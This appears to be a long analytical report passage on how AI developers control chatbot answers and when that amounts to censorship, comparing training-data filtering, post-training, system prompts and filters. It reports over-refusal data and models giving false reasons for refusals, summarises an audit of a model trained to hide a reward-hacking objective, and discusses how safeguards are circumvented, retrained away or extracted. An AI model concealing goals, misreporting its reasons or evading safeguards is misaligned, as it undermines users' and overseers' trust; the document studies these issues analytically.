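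The deleted answers that Ablove and colleagues recorded on Chinese services were more direct evidence of a filter than any comparison of refusal rates could be. Asking the model for its reasons is much less useful, because it can confidently explain a rule that doesn't exist.

### Looking inside the model

A model may also have a tendency that testers never think to ask about. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and asked others to discover them, to study whether access to the weights helps.

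In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF and conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done.

| Access | Teams that found the hidden objective |
|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| Conversation with the model only | 0 of 1 |

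The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. An auditor can look for features that are active when they shouldn't be, such as one for reward models when the user has asked for a recipe.

The result suggests that access matters, but one unsuccessful team is very little evidence. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the team that failed would be the one with the least access. The experiment also can't show how much of the advantage came from the weights, because the three successful teams had the training data too.

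*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model, and worse with tools that examined its internal activity. Varied prompts may therefore make up for some lack of access to a model's weights, at least until tools for examining internal activity improve.

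Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in a commercial product. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by studying Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but occasionally answered correctly. The correct answers indicate that the models had the knowledge but training had suppressed it.

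A tester without access to a model's weights can still uncover knowledge that the model usually withholds, because asking often enough will probably produce a rare correct answer. But the tester has to recognise that answer as correct, which is harder for an obscure event than for a famous massacre. Neither repeated questions nor a sparse autoencoder can show who decided that the model should withhold the answer, or why.

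### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board normally reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In March 2026 it used matched requests to test whether language models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the trust that pays for the Board, but had no role in the research.

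The Board selected ten jurisdictions. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government in general.

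Each model received seven requests about each target. Two were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. With five repetitions, this made

10 models × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repetitions = 14,000 requests

Technical failures reduced the total to 13,524 responses. A language model classified each one as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, so the refusal figures include some deflections.

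Models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 45% of those about China, according to Calvert. Refusal rates for the other requests hardly differed between the two groups. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both, and refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

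The Board also estimated the difference with a statistical model that allows for variation between language models, jurisdictions and targets. It uses odds, which are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of compliance. From the overall percentages,

odds ratio = (0.34 / 0.66) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 3.2

After the adjustment, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The adjusted ratio is larger mainly because the overall percentages mix models that almost never refuse with models that often do. The interval is wide, but its lower end is well above 1, the value for no difference.

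The average hides large differences between models, as the results for eight of them show:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% refused | 59% refused |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

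Some American models had gaps as large as DeepSeek's or larger, so Chinese regulation can't be the main explanation. Google's two models also behaved quite differently, which makes a single company-wide policy unlikely, although Google could have applied a policy to only one of them.

The models' stated reasons were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer about President Erdoğan of Turkey, and its stated reason was a rule that applied to any political figure in any country. But it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles, and none about Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the king of Thailand. Five requests are a small sample for any single leader, because a model that refuses half the time at random would refuse all five about 3% of the time. It is much harder to attribute to chance the full pattern of three leaders with no flyers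 and two with all five.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The second answer often seems to reflect concern for the user's safety, which would explain the apparent contradiction. Of 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such responses about permissive places. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reasoning a model displays is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

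### Why the Board could not find the cause

The Board's researchers used cloud APIs with the adjustable safety filters turned off, so those filters and the chat apps' system prompts can't have caused the refusals. They wrote every request in English and sent it from an Australian internet address, so neither the language nor the user's location can explain the gap.

The remaining possible causes are the training data, the post-training and any control that the companies don't let API customers switch off. A model might have learned from news reports that people go to prison for criticising the Thai king. Human evaluators might have preferred refusals to answers that could endanger someone. A company might have trained the model to follow particular countries' laws, with or without pressure from a government. Any of these could produce the same refusal, and several could operate at once. The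 Board suggests that weak differences may come from training data and more consistent ones from post-training, but it didn't test this.

Refusals may depend on how controversial a place is in the models' training text rather than on how repressive its laws are, though the two often coincide. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president.

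The flyer request also makes the cause harder to identify because it began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned. A flyer about the Saudi government was therefore apparently for use in Saudi Arabia, where handing it out could be dangerous. The study didn't test protests in Brisbane, although the Board warns that people who want to protest there against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help, and Calvert repeats the example. Placing every protest in Brisbane and changing only the government criticised would show how much of the gap remained when local arrest was less of a danger. The limerick request mentions no protest, and models generally refused it less often.

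The Board could have investigated part of the question without the companies' help. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek's two and Llama 4 Maverick, have open weights. Where a matching base model is available, researchers could have it continue a flyer about each leader. If it continued all the flyers equally readily, the gap must have appeared in post-training. For the other seven models, the companies would have to provide versions saved before and after each stage of training.

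To learn which part of post-training caused the gap, researchers would need the preference comparisons, the guidelines and the instructions to evaluators. They could then remove the examples about restrictive countries, repeat the training and see whether the gap closed. A company could run this experiment on its own model, but an outsider with only API access could not.

Even that would show how an answer was controlled, but not necessarily why. A training example in which the model refuses to criticise the Thai king looks the same whether an employee wrote it to protect users from arrest or because an official had complained. The Board therefore asks companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage of its development, as some social media companies already do for requests about posts. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced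 an answer and which country imposed it.

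## The methods side by side

The four methods differ widely in price, speed and weaknesses. These differences matter to the company choosing a method, even though an outsider often can't tell which one produced a refusal.

### Two published comparisons

Wang and Göksel divide the controls into three layers: the choice of training data, post-training, and the application layer, which includes system prompts and filters. They claim that each layer closer to the user is "slightly cheaper to implement" but easier to circumvent. They give no figures, and "slightly" understates the difference, because pretraining a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and editing a system prompt costs almost nothing.

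Their claim about circumvention is also hard to reconcile with their argument elsewhere in the essay that developers have to rely on the application layer because users get past post-training so easily. If the application layer were always easier to get past than post-training, it would add little protection.

Ball and Hackemann use the same three stages but rate them on more points:

| | Training data | Post-training | Run time |
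|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Run-time system |
| Computing | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings describe how easily a company or government could misuse each method, not how well the method works or what outsiders can see. The last column also combines system prompts with filters, which differ greatly in cost and in how hard they are to get past. "Superficial" means that a control leaves the model's weights unchanged. Such a control can still be hard to get past, since a filter may block nearly every attempt.

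Both comparisons rest on judgement rather than measurement. Ball and Hackemann support theirs with technical papers and news reports, but they didn't test the methods against one another.

### What evaluation frameworks measure

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on a narrower set of questions in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They compared several kinds of post-training on LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and scored the results on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, diversity, and whether a refusal offered the user a constructive alternative.

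Besides RLHF and DPO, they tested KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which learns from example answers and comparisons at the same time. Their safety scores include both of the rates needed to judge efficacy:

| Method | Harmful answers, familiar requests | Harmful answers, first new set | Harmful answers, second new set | Ordinary requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
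| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 1.1% to 1.3% |
| RLHF | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% | 0% to 1.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 0% to 1.5% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 0.4% to 1.5% |

The "familiar" requests came from the same collection as the training examples. All four methods did fairly well on those, but only RLHF and DPO worked well on requests from elsewhere. A company that tested only on requests like its training examples could therefore badly overestimate how well its refusals work.

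The starting model was fine-tuned on example answers that included no safety material, so its poor scores don't show that supervised fine-tuning is a weak method. The low rates of wrong refusal also need some caution, because most of the ordinary requests were far from anything the model should refuse. The researchers limited how far RLHF could move the model from its starting point, after finding that wrong refusals rose steeply beyond that limit.

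No method was best on every measure. Models trained with DPO and KTO gave the most accurate answers to unfamiliar requests, but the DPO models' answers tended to be long. Models trained with RLHF best combined brevity with helpful refusals.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of control. It compares post-trained models, base models given four examples in the prompt, and "aligners", separate models that rewrite another model's answers. IBM researchers presented the framework under the name *MEAL*. It has four parts: detection of harmful answers, improvement of those answers, speed and memory use, and resistance to misuse.

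An aligner works at run time, like a filter, but it can replace an answer instead of blocking it. Unlike the filters described earlier, it could let a company change the slant of an answer without modifying the original model.

The best general-purpose detector caught 71% of harmful answers in one test, and 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Together with its overall accuracy of 79%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless answers.

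To measure safety, Azmat and colleagues gave the models 313 forbidden requests and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). The three base models scored between 0.31 and 0.45. Post-training lowered two of these scores to about 0.02 but raised the third, Mistral's, to 0.67. Four examples in the prompt brought all three below 0.05, averaged over the six categories of harm.

That result doesn't necessarily mean the cheaper method works better, because a low score can also come from a useless answer, which base models often give. The researchers also tested deliberate circumvention only on the base models and the aligners, so we can't tell from their results whether prompts are easier to get past than post-training.

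The aligners ranked differently on different measures. The smallest of the three, with 2 billion weights, was the fastest, and language models acting as judges preferred its corrections to the original answers at least 98% of the time. But it was the least safe on forbidden requests. The judges agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

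Azmat and colleagues acknowledge that they have no sound way to combine such different measures into one score. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026) proposes a score for efficacy alone, the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs left alone:

score = 2 × caught × left alone / (caught + left alone)

A system that blocked everything would score 0, which is an advantage over counting refusals. However, the score doesn't reflect how rare the forbidden subject is. A filter that catches 95% of forbidden questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others scores 0.972, while one that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3% scores 0.980. If only 1,000 questions in a million were forbidden, the second filter would block 40 more forbidden questions than the first, but also about 25,000 more permitted ones.

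Of the five measures, Janiak and colleagues cover only efficacy, and only for post-training. Azmat and colleagues cover efficacy, the cost of running a control and some kinds of circumvention, but not the cost of training. Neither team measures adaptability or transparency, and neither tests training-data filtering.

### The four methods on the five measures

The table below draws mainly on the evidence in the earlier sections. "Strong" marks a finding that several sources support or that follows from how the method works. "Moderate" marks one that rests on a few experiments or a company's own figures, and "weak" marks one that rests on isolated cases or inference.

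| | Training data | Post-training | System prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 1% of training computing if planned in advance, a new pretraining run if not (moderate) | Small next to pretraining, about $10,000 of computing in one case (moderate) | Almost nothing to write, plus a small charge per conversation (strong) | From almost nothing to about 24% more computing for every answer (moderate) |
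| Efficacy | High for narrow technical subjects in small models (moderate), probably low for famous events (weak) | Good on direct questions, with over-refusal that is hard to predict (moderate) | Good for precise instructions, erratic for attitudes (weak) | High for a few hazardous subjects, with few mistaken blocks (moderate), probably lower for politics (weak) |
| Adaptability | Weeks or months to remove a subject (strong) | Days or weeks (moderate) | Minutes (strong) | Minutes for word lists and written policies, longer for trained classifiers (moderate) |
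| Transparency | Poor, because a gap looks like ordinary ignorance (moderate) | Mixed, because refusals show but slant often doesn't (moderate) | Poor until someone publishes or extracts the prompt, then good (strong) | Mixed, because a deleted answer is obvious but a politely worded block isn't (moderate) |
| Circumvention | Easy for anyone who has the missing text, otherwise hard even with the weights (moderate) | Takes patience on a hosted model; retraining removes it from downloaded weights (strong) | Sometimes needs no skill on a hosted model (moderate); absent from downloaded weights (strong) | Takes minutes to many expert hours on a hosted model (moderate); absent from downloaded weights (strong) |

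The evidence is strongest on speed, which depends mostly on how each method works. It is weakest on how well the methods suppress political subjects, because nearly all the careful experiments concern weapons, medicine or general harmfulness.

### Are controls closer to the user cheaper and weaker?

The claim about cost holds for installing a control but not always for running it. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on computing to train a model to refuse certain requests. A filter that adds 1% to the cost of every answer would cost more than that training once the company has spent $1 million on answering questions. If the filter adds 23.7%, as one of Anthropic's earlier systems did, it would cost more after about $42,000. A busy chatbot would reach either amount quickly.

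For someone using a hosted model, strong filters also don't fit the claimed ranking of methods by ease of circumvention. In Anthropic's tests with prompts from human attackers, filters prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training did. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by the testers' own estimates, finding an approach that got detailed answers to every forbidden question took an average of 27 hours against the older filters. Testers found only one such approach against a later version, and it took 100 hours. These estimates concern a few hazardous subjects that Anthropic had tried especially hard to protect.

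Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but this fell to 32.3% and 49% when the researchers put the questions in two forms that could evade the older filters. The loss would matter less for a simple question about a political event.

But a user may get past a keyword list by accident. So how hard it is to get past a control on a hosted model depends less on how close the control is to the user than on how much work the company has put into it.

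Training-data filtering doesn't fit the claimed order on a hosted model either. It is the layer furthest from the user, yet a user can overcome it by pasting in an article or letting the chatbot search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find hazardous information with a search tool gains little from having the model repeat it. The same is true of political facts on an open internet. If a government also blocks the relevant websites, the user and the chatbot may both be unable to find the text, and filtering becomes much harder to overcome.

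The claimed order mostly holds for someone who has the model's weights. That person can run the model without its system prompts and filters, including those that took experts many hours to defeat. The effects of post-training remain until someone retrains the model, and O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which several hundred training steps or fewer undid existing post-training safeguards. Their own models, trained on filtered data, withstood 10,000 steps.

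Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own, somewhat older chips. The researchers note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. Finding suitable text is harder, but anyone with a copy of a banned news story can paste it in, so for such a story the deepest control is easier to overcome than a trained refusal.

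### One forbidden question, in a day and in a year

Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from describing a police shooting that happened ten years ago. The chatbot is a hosted model with web search. It receives a million questions a day, of which 1,000 concern the shooting. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

If the company has one day, an employee can within minutes, and at almost no cost, add the name of the square where the shooting happened to a keyword list. The list might stop 700 of the 1,000 questions, along with 3,000 from tourists and local residents. It would miss questions that described the event without naming the square. Testers would soon notice that the square's name always produced the same message.

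A 50-token instruction in the system prompt would work just as fast and cover more wordings. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost $50 a day, or about $18,000 a year. The model might start declining questions about other police shootings, and some persistent users would still get an answer. The instruction wouldn't apply to programmers who write their own system prompts through the API. If someone extracted it, outsiders could read exactly what the company had forbidden.

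A filter that reads a written policy could also start the same day, and it could cover API customers. To save computing, the company might run it only on messages that match a broad keyword list, which would be 20,000 a day, or 2% of the traffic. The filter could then let the tourists' questions through. It would miss any question that didn't match the list, and outsiders would see that something was blocked but not the policy behind it.

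The company could fit a short post-training run into the day, but it would have little time to check what else the run had changed. Filtering the training data would not help by the deadline, because the chatbot would still be using the old weights. Whichever method it chose, the company would also have to block search results about the shooting, or at least check the answers the model wrote from them.

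If the company has a year, it can train a classifier. It would write down what users may still ask about the police, generate examples of allowed and forbidden questions, and correct the mistakes found in testing. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight filter whose developers label each training example with the part of the policy it covers, so that they can trace a mistake to that part and generate more examples for it. At run time the filter returns only a verdict and a broad category, so users don't see the finer labels.

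Building the classifier would take weeks of staff time, and running it would add a little to the cost of every answer. If it caught 95% of the forbidden questions and wrongly blocked 0.05% of the rest, it would stop 950 forbidden questions and about 500 permitted ones each day. Outsiders would notice fewer odd refusals than with the keyword list, so the rule would be harder to detect. An expert might still get past the classifier, and the 50 forbidden questions it missed each day would also get through.

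The company could also add a few hundred example refusals to its next scheduled round of post-training, for little more than the cost of writing and checking them. If the new model still answered 5% of the time, about 50 people a day would get an answer without trying to circumvent the refusals. The model might also start refusing questions about other shootings. Testers who had saved earlier answers could date the change to the new model's release, but they wouldn't see the training examples.

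Removing the shooting from the training data makes financial sense only if the company already plans to pretrain a new model that year. Otherwise it would pay for a new model just to suppress one event. The filter would also delete some pages about the city, its police and its politics, and the model might still learn of the shooting from a passing mention in a biography. Outsiders would see vague or mistaken answers with no obvious cause. Anyone with a newspaper article could give the model the missing facts.

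The practical choice is to use an instruction and a filter that applies a written policy on the first day, then add a trained classifier and some post-training when they are ready. Filtering the training data is hardly worth the trouble for an event this well documented.

If the company had released the model's weights before the court's order, none of these measures would affect copies people had already downloaded. A version released at the end of the year would reflect the post-training and any data filtering, but would not include the instruction or the classifier.

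### Why companies combine methods

Companies often use several controls at once because the controls fail in different situations. A trained refusal still works when an API customer leaves out the company's system prompt. A filter can catch an answer that the model should have refused to write. A company can also use a quick control while it prepares a slower, more precise one.

If two controls made their mistakes independently, the share of forbidden requests that got past both would be

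share missed by both = share missed by the first × share missed by the second

If post-training misses 14%, a filter misses 5%, and the two fail independently, only 0.7% would get through. Real controls do worse, because an unusual wording that gets past the model's training may get past the filter too.

Mistaken refusals accumulate in the opposite way, since either control is enough to block a permitted request:

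over-refusal = 1 − (1 − first rate) × (1 − second rate)

If post-training wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5%, together they stop about 2.5%. Each added control makes circumvention harder but also blocks more permitted requests, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and added a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal signals. Each method made up for a weakness of the other, and together they protected the models better across the range of tests than either did alone. But none of the defences held against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text.

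Combining controls also makes a policy harder to reverse. A company can delete a refusal instruction in minutes, but if post-training also taught the model to refuse, the chatbot may keep refusing until the next model is ready. Outsiders could easily mistake those refusals for the company's current policy.

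## When control of a model's answers is censorship

Under the working definition, a company censors its chatbot when it hides information about a police shooting on a court's orders, and also when it withholds instructions for making nerve gas. Many people would use the word "censorship" only for the police shooting. Some of them reject the definition as too broad, while others accept it but want a way to tell justified censorship from unjustified censorship.

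### The dispute over the word

Wang and Göksel prefer the broad definition because the name a company gives its controls affects how closely people examine them. "Content policy", "moderation" and "safety measures" can all refer to the same techniques. Wang and Göksel consider "alignment" the most misleading name because it sounds purely positive. They add that people debating alignment mostly discuss models or users becoming too powerful, and overlook the companies that build the models and the states that influence those companies.

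Their claim that all alignment is censorship goes further than their own definition, which requires an intention to suppress certain content. Teaching a base model to answer a question instead of adding five more questions makes some text less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, but the developer isn't trying to suppress lists of questions. Training in arithmetic doesn't fit the definition either. Refusal training does, because it is intended to suppress certain content.

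A broad definition of censorship can also help the censors it is meant to expose. If withholding bomb-making instructions counts as censorship, a government that deletes reports of a massacre can reply that everyone censors. Ball and Hackemann quote a narrower dictionary definition, in which an authority blocks communications because they include or support certain ideas. Withholding a nerve gas recipe arguably falls outside that definition, because a company does it to keep people from using the recipe.

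But ideas and practical help are hard to separate in politics. Help with organising a petition is practical too, and officials can say that they object to disorder, not to opinions. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused many requests to organise people, even in support of the government. A definition limited to ideas might exclude those refusals, although they are among the clearest examples of political control. The broad definition includes them but needs a separate test of which censorship is wrong.

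### The developer as a speaker

Others compare a developer to a newspaper editor. An editor who rejects an article isn't censoring the writer, who can publish it elsewhere. A state that forced the newspaper to print it would violate the newspaper's freedom. On this view, a model's answers are partly the developer's expression, and the real danger is state interference.

Ball and Hackemann, citing the legal scholar Bassini and researchers for the US Congress, think the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models or express particular views. The Constitution might also partly protect a company that manipulates its own model. TechFreedom relies on the same protection in objecting to the FTC's proposal on hidden steering.

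The comparison between a chatbot company and a newspaper editor works best when the company openly offers, say, a socialist or Christian chatbot. It works less well for a general assistant, because someone who asks how to register to vote wants the procedure, not the company's opinion. Newspaper readers can see what the editor chose to print, while chatbot users rarely see the instructions behind an answer. Even if the law protects a company's choice, that choice can deprive users of information.

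According to Wang and Göksel, developers try to avoid copyright claims by saying that they produce content rather than merely host it. Claiming the answers as their own could make developers liable for them in cases where a social media platform wouldn't be liable for its users' posts.

### Dual-use methods

Ball and Hackemann are less concerned with the word "censorship" than with who uses the methods. They call alignment a dual-use technology, like nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. Their warning about more precise classifiers applies to every alignment method, because all of them can also be used for bad purposes.

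They count a use as misuse if it either violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. A rule against discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre meets the first condition. xAI's instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk of spreading misinformation seems to have met the second, at least until users discovered it.

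The private-interest condition is hard to apply, because nearly everything a company does serves its interests and most of its rules are hidden. A chatbot that avoids recommending a competitor's product would count as censorship if users lose anything as a result, since Ball and Hackemann don't specify how large the loss must be. The human-rights condition is more precise, but only because human-rights law already contains a test.

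Some critics would end alignment research because of this danger. Ball and Hackemann summarise their argument that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content. On this view, ways around a model's safeguards would protect freedom, as virtual private networks do for people whose governments block websites. Ball and Hackemann reply that poorly aligned chatbots have been linked to suicides and could help criminals and terrorists. The comparison with Word is also flawed because a chatbot, unlike Word, may supply all the expertise in a document.

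Other critics consider the danger exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and because constitutions and courts limit what officials can demand in democracies. However, a slanted answer may go unnoticed, unlike a ban, and courts can only rule on controls that someone has discovered. Their rulings may also have little effect on a foreign developer.

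Competition offers some protection too. In the Oversight Board's test, two models refused none of the requests for critical material, so a user refused by another model could have switched to one of them. Ball and Hackemann want more competition because they think no single model can be neutral. But they doubt that the present market provides enough, because the cost of entry leaves a few companies in control. A company that wants to sell in a large, restrictive country might apply that country's rules everywhere to avoid maintaining separate versions. Competition also does little for users who don't know that their chatbot has left something out.

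### The test in human-rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets that part of the treaty and explains when a state may restrict this freedom.

The state must set out the restriction in a law that the public can read. It must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it can't let officials restrict whatever they like. China's ban on content that harms the nation's image is public but vague.

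The restriction must also aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate. The state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. For example, a ban on advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, fails if the state could protect them without restricting expression.

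The UN Human Rights Committee applies these conditions to websites and search engines as well as print. In October 2025, free-expression officials from the UN and from regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa extended them to AI. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* adds that restrictions must not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire. In a June 2026 report, Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, again called for restrictions to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

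The treaty binds states, which also have some duty to protect people from private interference. Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Oversight Board notes that, under these principles, companies should seek ways to honour human rights even when they face conflicting demands. A company's content policy isn't a law, so the test applies to it only by analogy. The closest equivalent to a public, precise law is a published rule that employees cannot stretch as they please.

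OpenAI's 2024 instruction on voter registration illustrates the analogy. Keeping people from missing a deadline protects their right to vote, which is a legitimate aim. But OpenAI kept the instruction secret, and Anthropic's less restrictive approach to the same election suggests the instruction may not have been necessary. In OpenAI's favour, the instruction referred users to an official site, so they lost an explanation but could still get the facts.

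### Who can impose a control

The five measures provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether a control is censorship. Cost largely determines who can impose one. Few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model, so a government that wants a subject removed from the training data usually has to work through one of them. But almost anyone who runs a chatbot can write a system prompt or attach a filter. As controls become cheaper, small businesses and individual employees could censor a model's answers, as well as governments and large companies.

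Cost can also be evidence of intention, which the working definition requires. Retraining a model to refuse one subject takes staff, computing and presumably somebody's approval, so a company that does it can't easily blame a lone employee, as xAI did for a line in its prompt. But expensive controls also have unintended effects. A developer that filters out text about chemical weapons may not have meant to remove accounts of a gas attack on civilians.

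High costs also make companies harder to check. Wang and Göksel note that outsiders can rarely afford to retrain a model to verify what a company says about its controls.

### Over-refusal and the fear of liability

The two efficacy rates help determine whether a control is proportionate. A control that stops few of its targets is hard to justify, because a proportionate restriction must be capable of achieving its purpose. A control that blocks many permitted questions is probably broader than necessary. In the earlier filter example, lowering the threshold from medium to low stopped 40 more forbidden questions and about 25,000 more permitted ones. That might be reasonable if answering any of the 40 could help someone kill thousands of people, but not if it would only embarrass a minister.

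Companies often have reasons to suppress lawful speech along with unlawful speech. Liu and colleagues explain this with the theory of collateral censorship, which they take from the legal scholars Wu (2011) and Balkin (2014) and which concerns intermediaries such as internet platforms. If the state punishes a platform for a user's unlawful post, but not for removing a lawful one, the platform will remove anything that looks risky, because it bears the penalty for a post and gets little of the benefit.

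A chatbot's developer isn't a typical intermediary, because its model writes the answers. Its incentives are similar, though, since most of an answer's value goes to the user. If p is the chance that an answer breaks the law, a company concerned only with money will refuse when

p × penalty > the company's gain from answering

Suppose, using invented figures, that the penalty for an unlawful answer is $10,000, and that an answer earns the company 1 cent and is worth $1 to the user. The company will refuse whenever the chance of breaking the law exceeds one in a million. If an unlawful answer also does $10,000 of harm, an answer with a one in 100,000 chance of being unlawful has an expected harm of 10 cents, well below its value to the user. The company still refuses, because the expected penalty is also 10 cents, ten times what it would earn. Competition reduces the problem if refusals drive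 customers away, because the company then gains more from answering.

Wang and Göksel expect the risk of liability to make chatbots more restrictive than social media. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Wang and Göksel argue that platforms already remove too much in two areas outside this protection, sex work and copyright. They also observed that ChatGPT refused a question about picking locks, although anyone can share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram. One refusal is weak evidence, and concern about burglary could explain it as easily as fear of a lawsuit.

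Collateral censorship complicates the rule that over-refusal doesn't count as censorship unless the company knows about it. A company that sets a very low threshold for blocking answers knows that it will block many lawful ones, even if it doesn't know which, so it has chosen to suppress them. The state that set the penalty shares the responsibility, even if no official wanted those particular answers suppressed.

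### How quickly a rule can come and go

If a control takes minutes to install, censors can use it to respond to political events as they happen. People are more willing to join a protest if they expect others to come, so information about a protest matters most in the days before it.

The same speed lets a company lift a restriction when the reason for it ends, which matters for proportionality. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state may restrict opinion polls immediately before an election, but it has criticised a state for blocking sources of political commentary during an election. A chatbot rule against discussing polls could be defensible as an instruction that the company deletes after the vote, but it would be much harder to defend if trained into the weights, where it might last until the next model.

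A restriction could last longer if developers train later models on text that earlier ones wrote. Wang and Göksel expect restrictions to accumulate this way and become harder to reverse. A control that is quick to change is easier both to abuse and to correct, so it needs an expiry date or regular review more than a long approval process.

### Contesting a rule

Users can contest a rule only if they know about it. When a platform deletes a post, the author can usually see that it is gone, and researchers can count deletions. Liu and colleagues point out that only the person who receives a chatbot's refusal can see it.

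The OSCE declaration calls on companies to let people appeal content decisions, with a deadline for the reply and human review available for difficult cases. Wang and Göksel also want appeals, along with standard reports on what companies suppress. Neither proposal explains in detail how an appeal against a chatbot would work. Restoring a deleted post corrects the mistake, but a chatbot's answer on Monday is little help to a person who wanted information for a protest on Saturday. An appeal would be more useful if it could change the rule for everyone, but the company would have to identify the rule behind the refusal.

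Partial disclosure can be useful. A company could publish the subjects that a filter covers, with examples of permitted and forbidden questions, and keep the blocking threshold and known weaknesses secret. Users could then argue that the filter covers too much without learning how to get past it.

### Who goes without the answer

A control that skilled users can get around may still keep information from almost everyone else. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes three kinds of censorship in China. Fear deters people with punishment. Friction makes information inconvenient to find, for instance by slowing websites or rearranging search results. Flooding distracts people with other material. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that internet users are mostly impatient, so small differences in convenience can greatly affect what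 they read.

Refusals and deflections work like friction. The share of people who go without an answer is roughly

share refused × (1 − share who persist × share of those who succeed)

Suppose a chatbot refuses everyone who asks about a massacre, and 10% of them reword the question or look elsewhere (the numbers are invented). Even if they all find the answer, the other 90% go without it. A censor might be quite satisfied with that result, although a security tester would say the control had failed completely.

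Hiding the control makes friction more effective. If a chatbot claims to have no information and only 2% of users doubt it, the other 98% don't get the information. Visible censorship can have the opposite effect, because people learn from it that there is something to find. After China blocked Instagram, many people got around the national firewall for the first time, according to research by Roberts and Will Hobbs.

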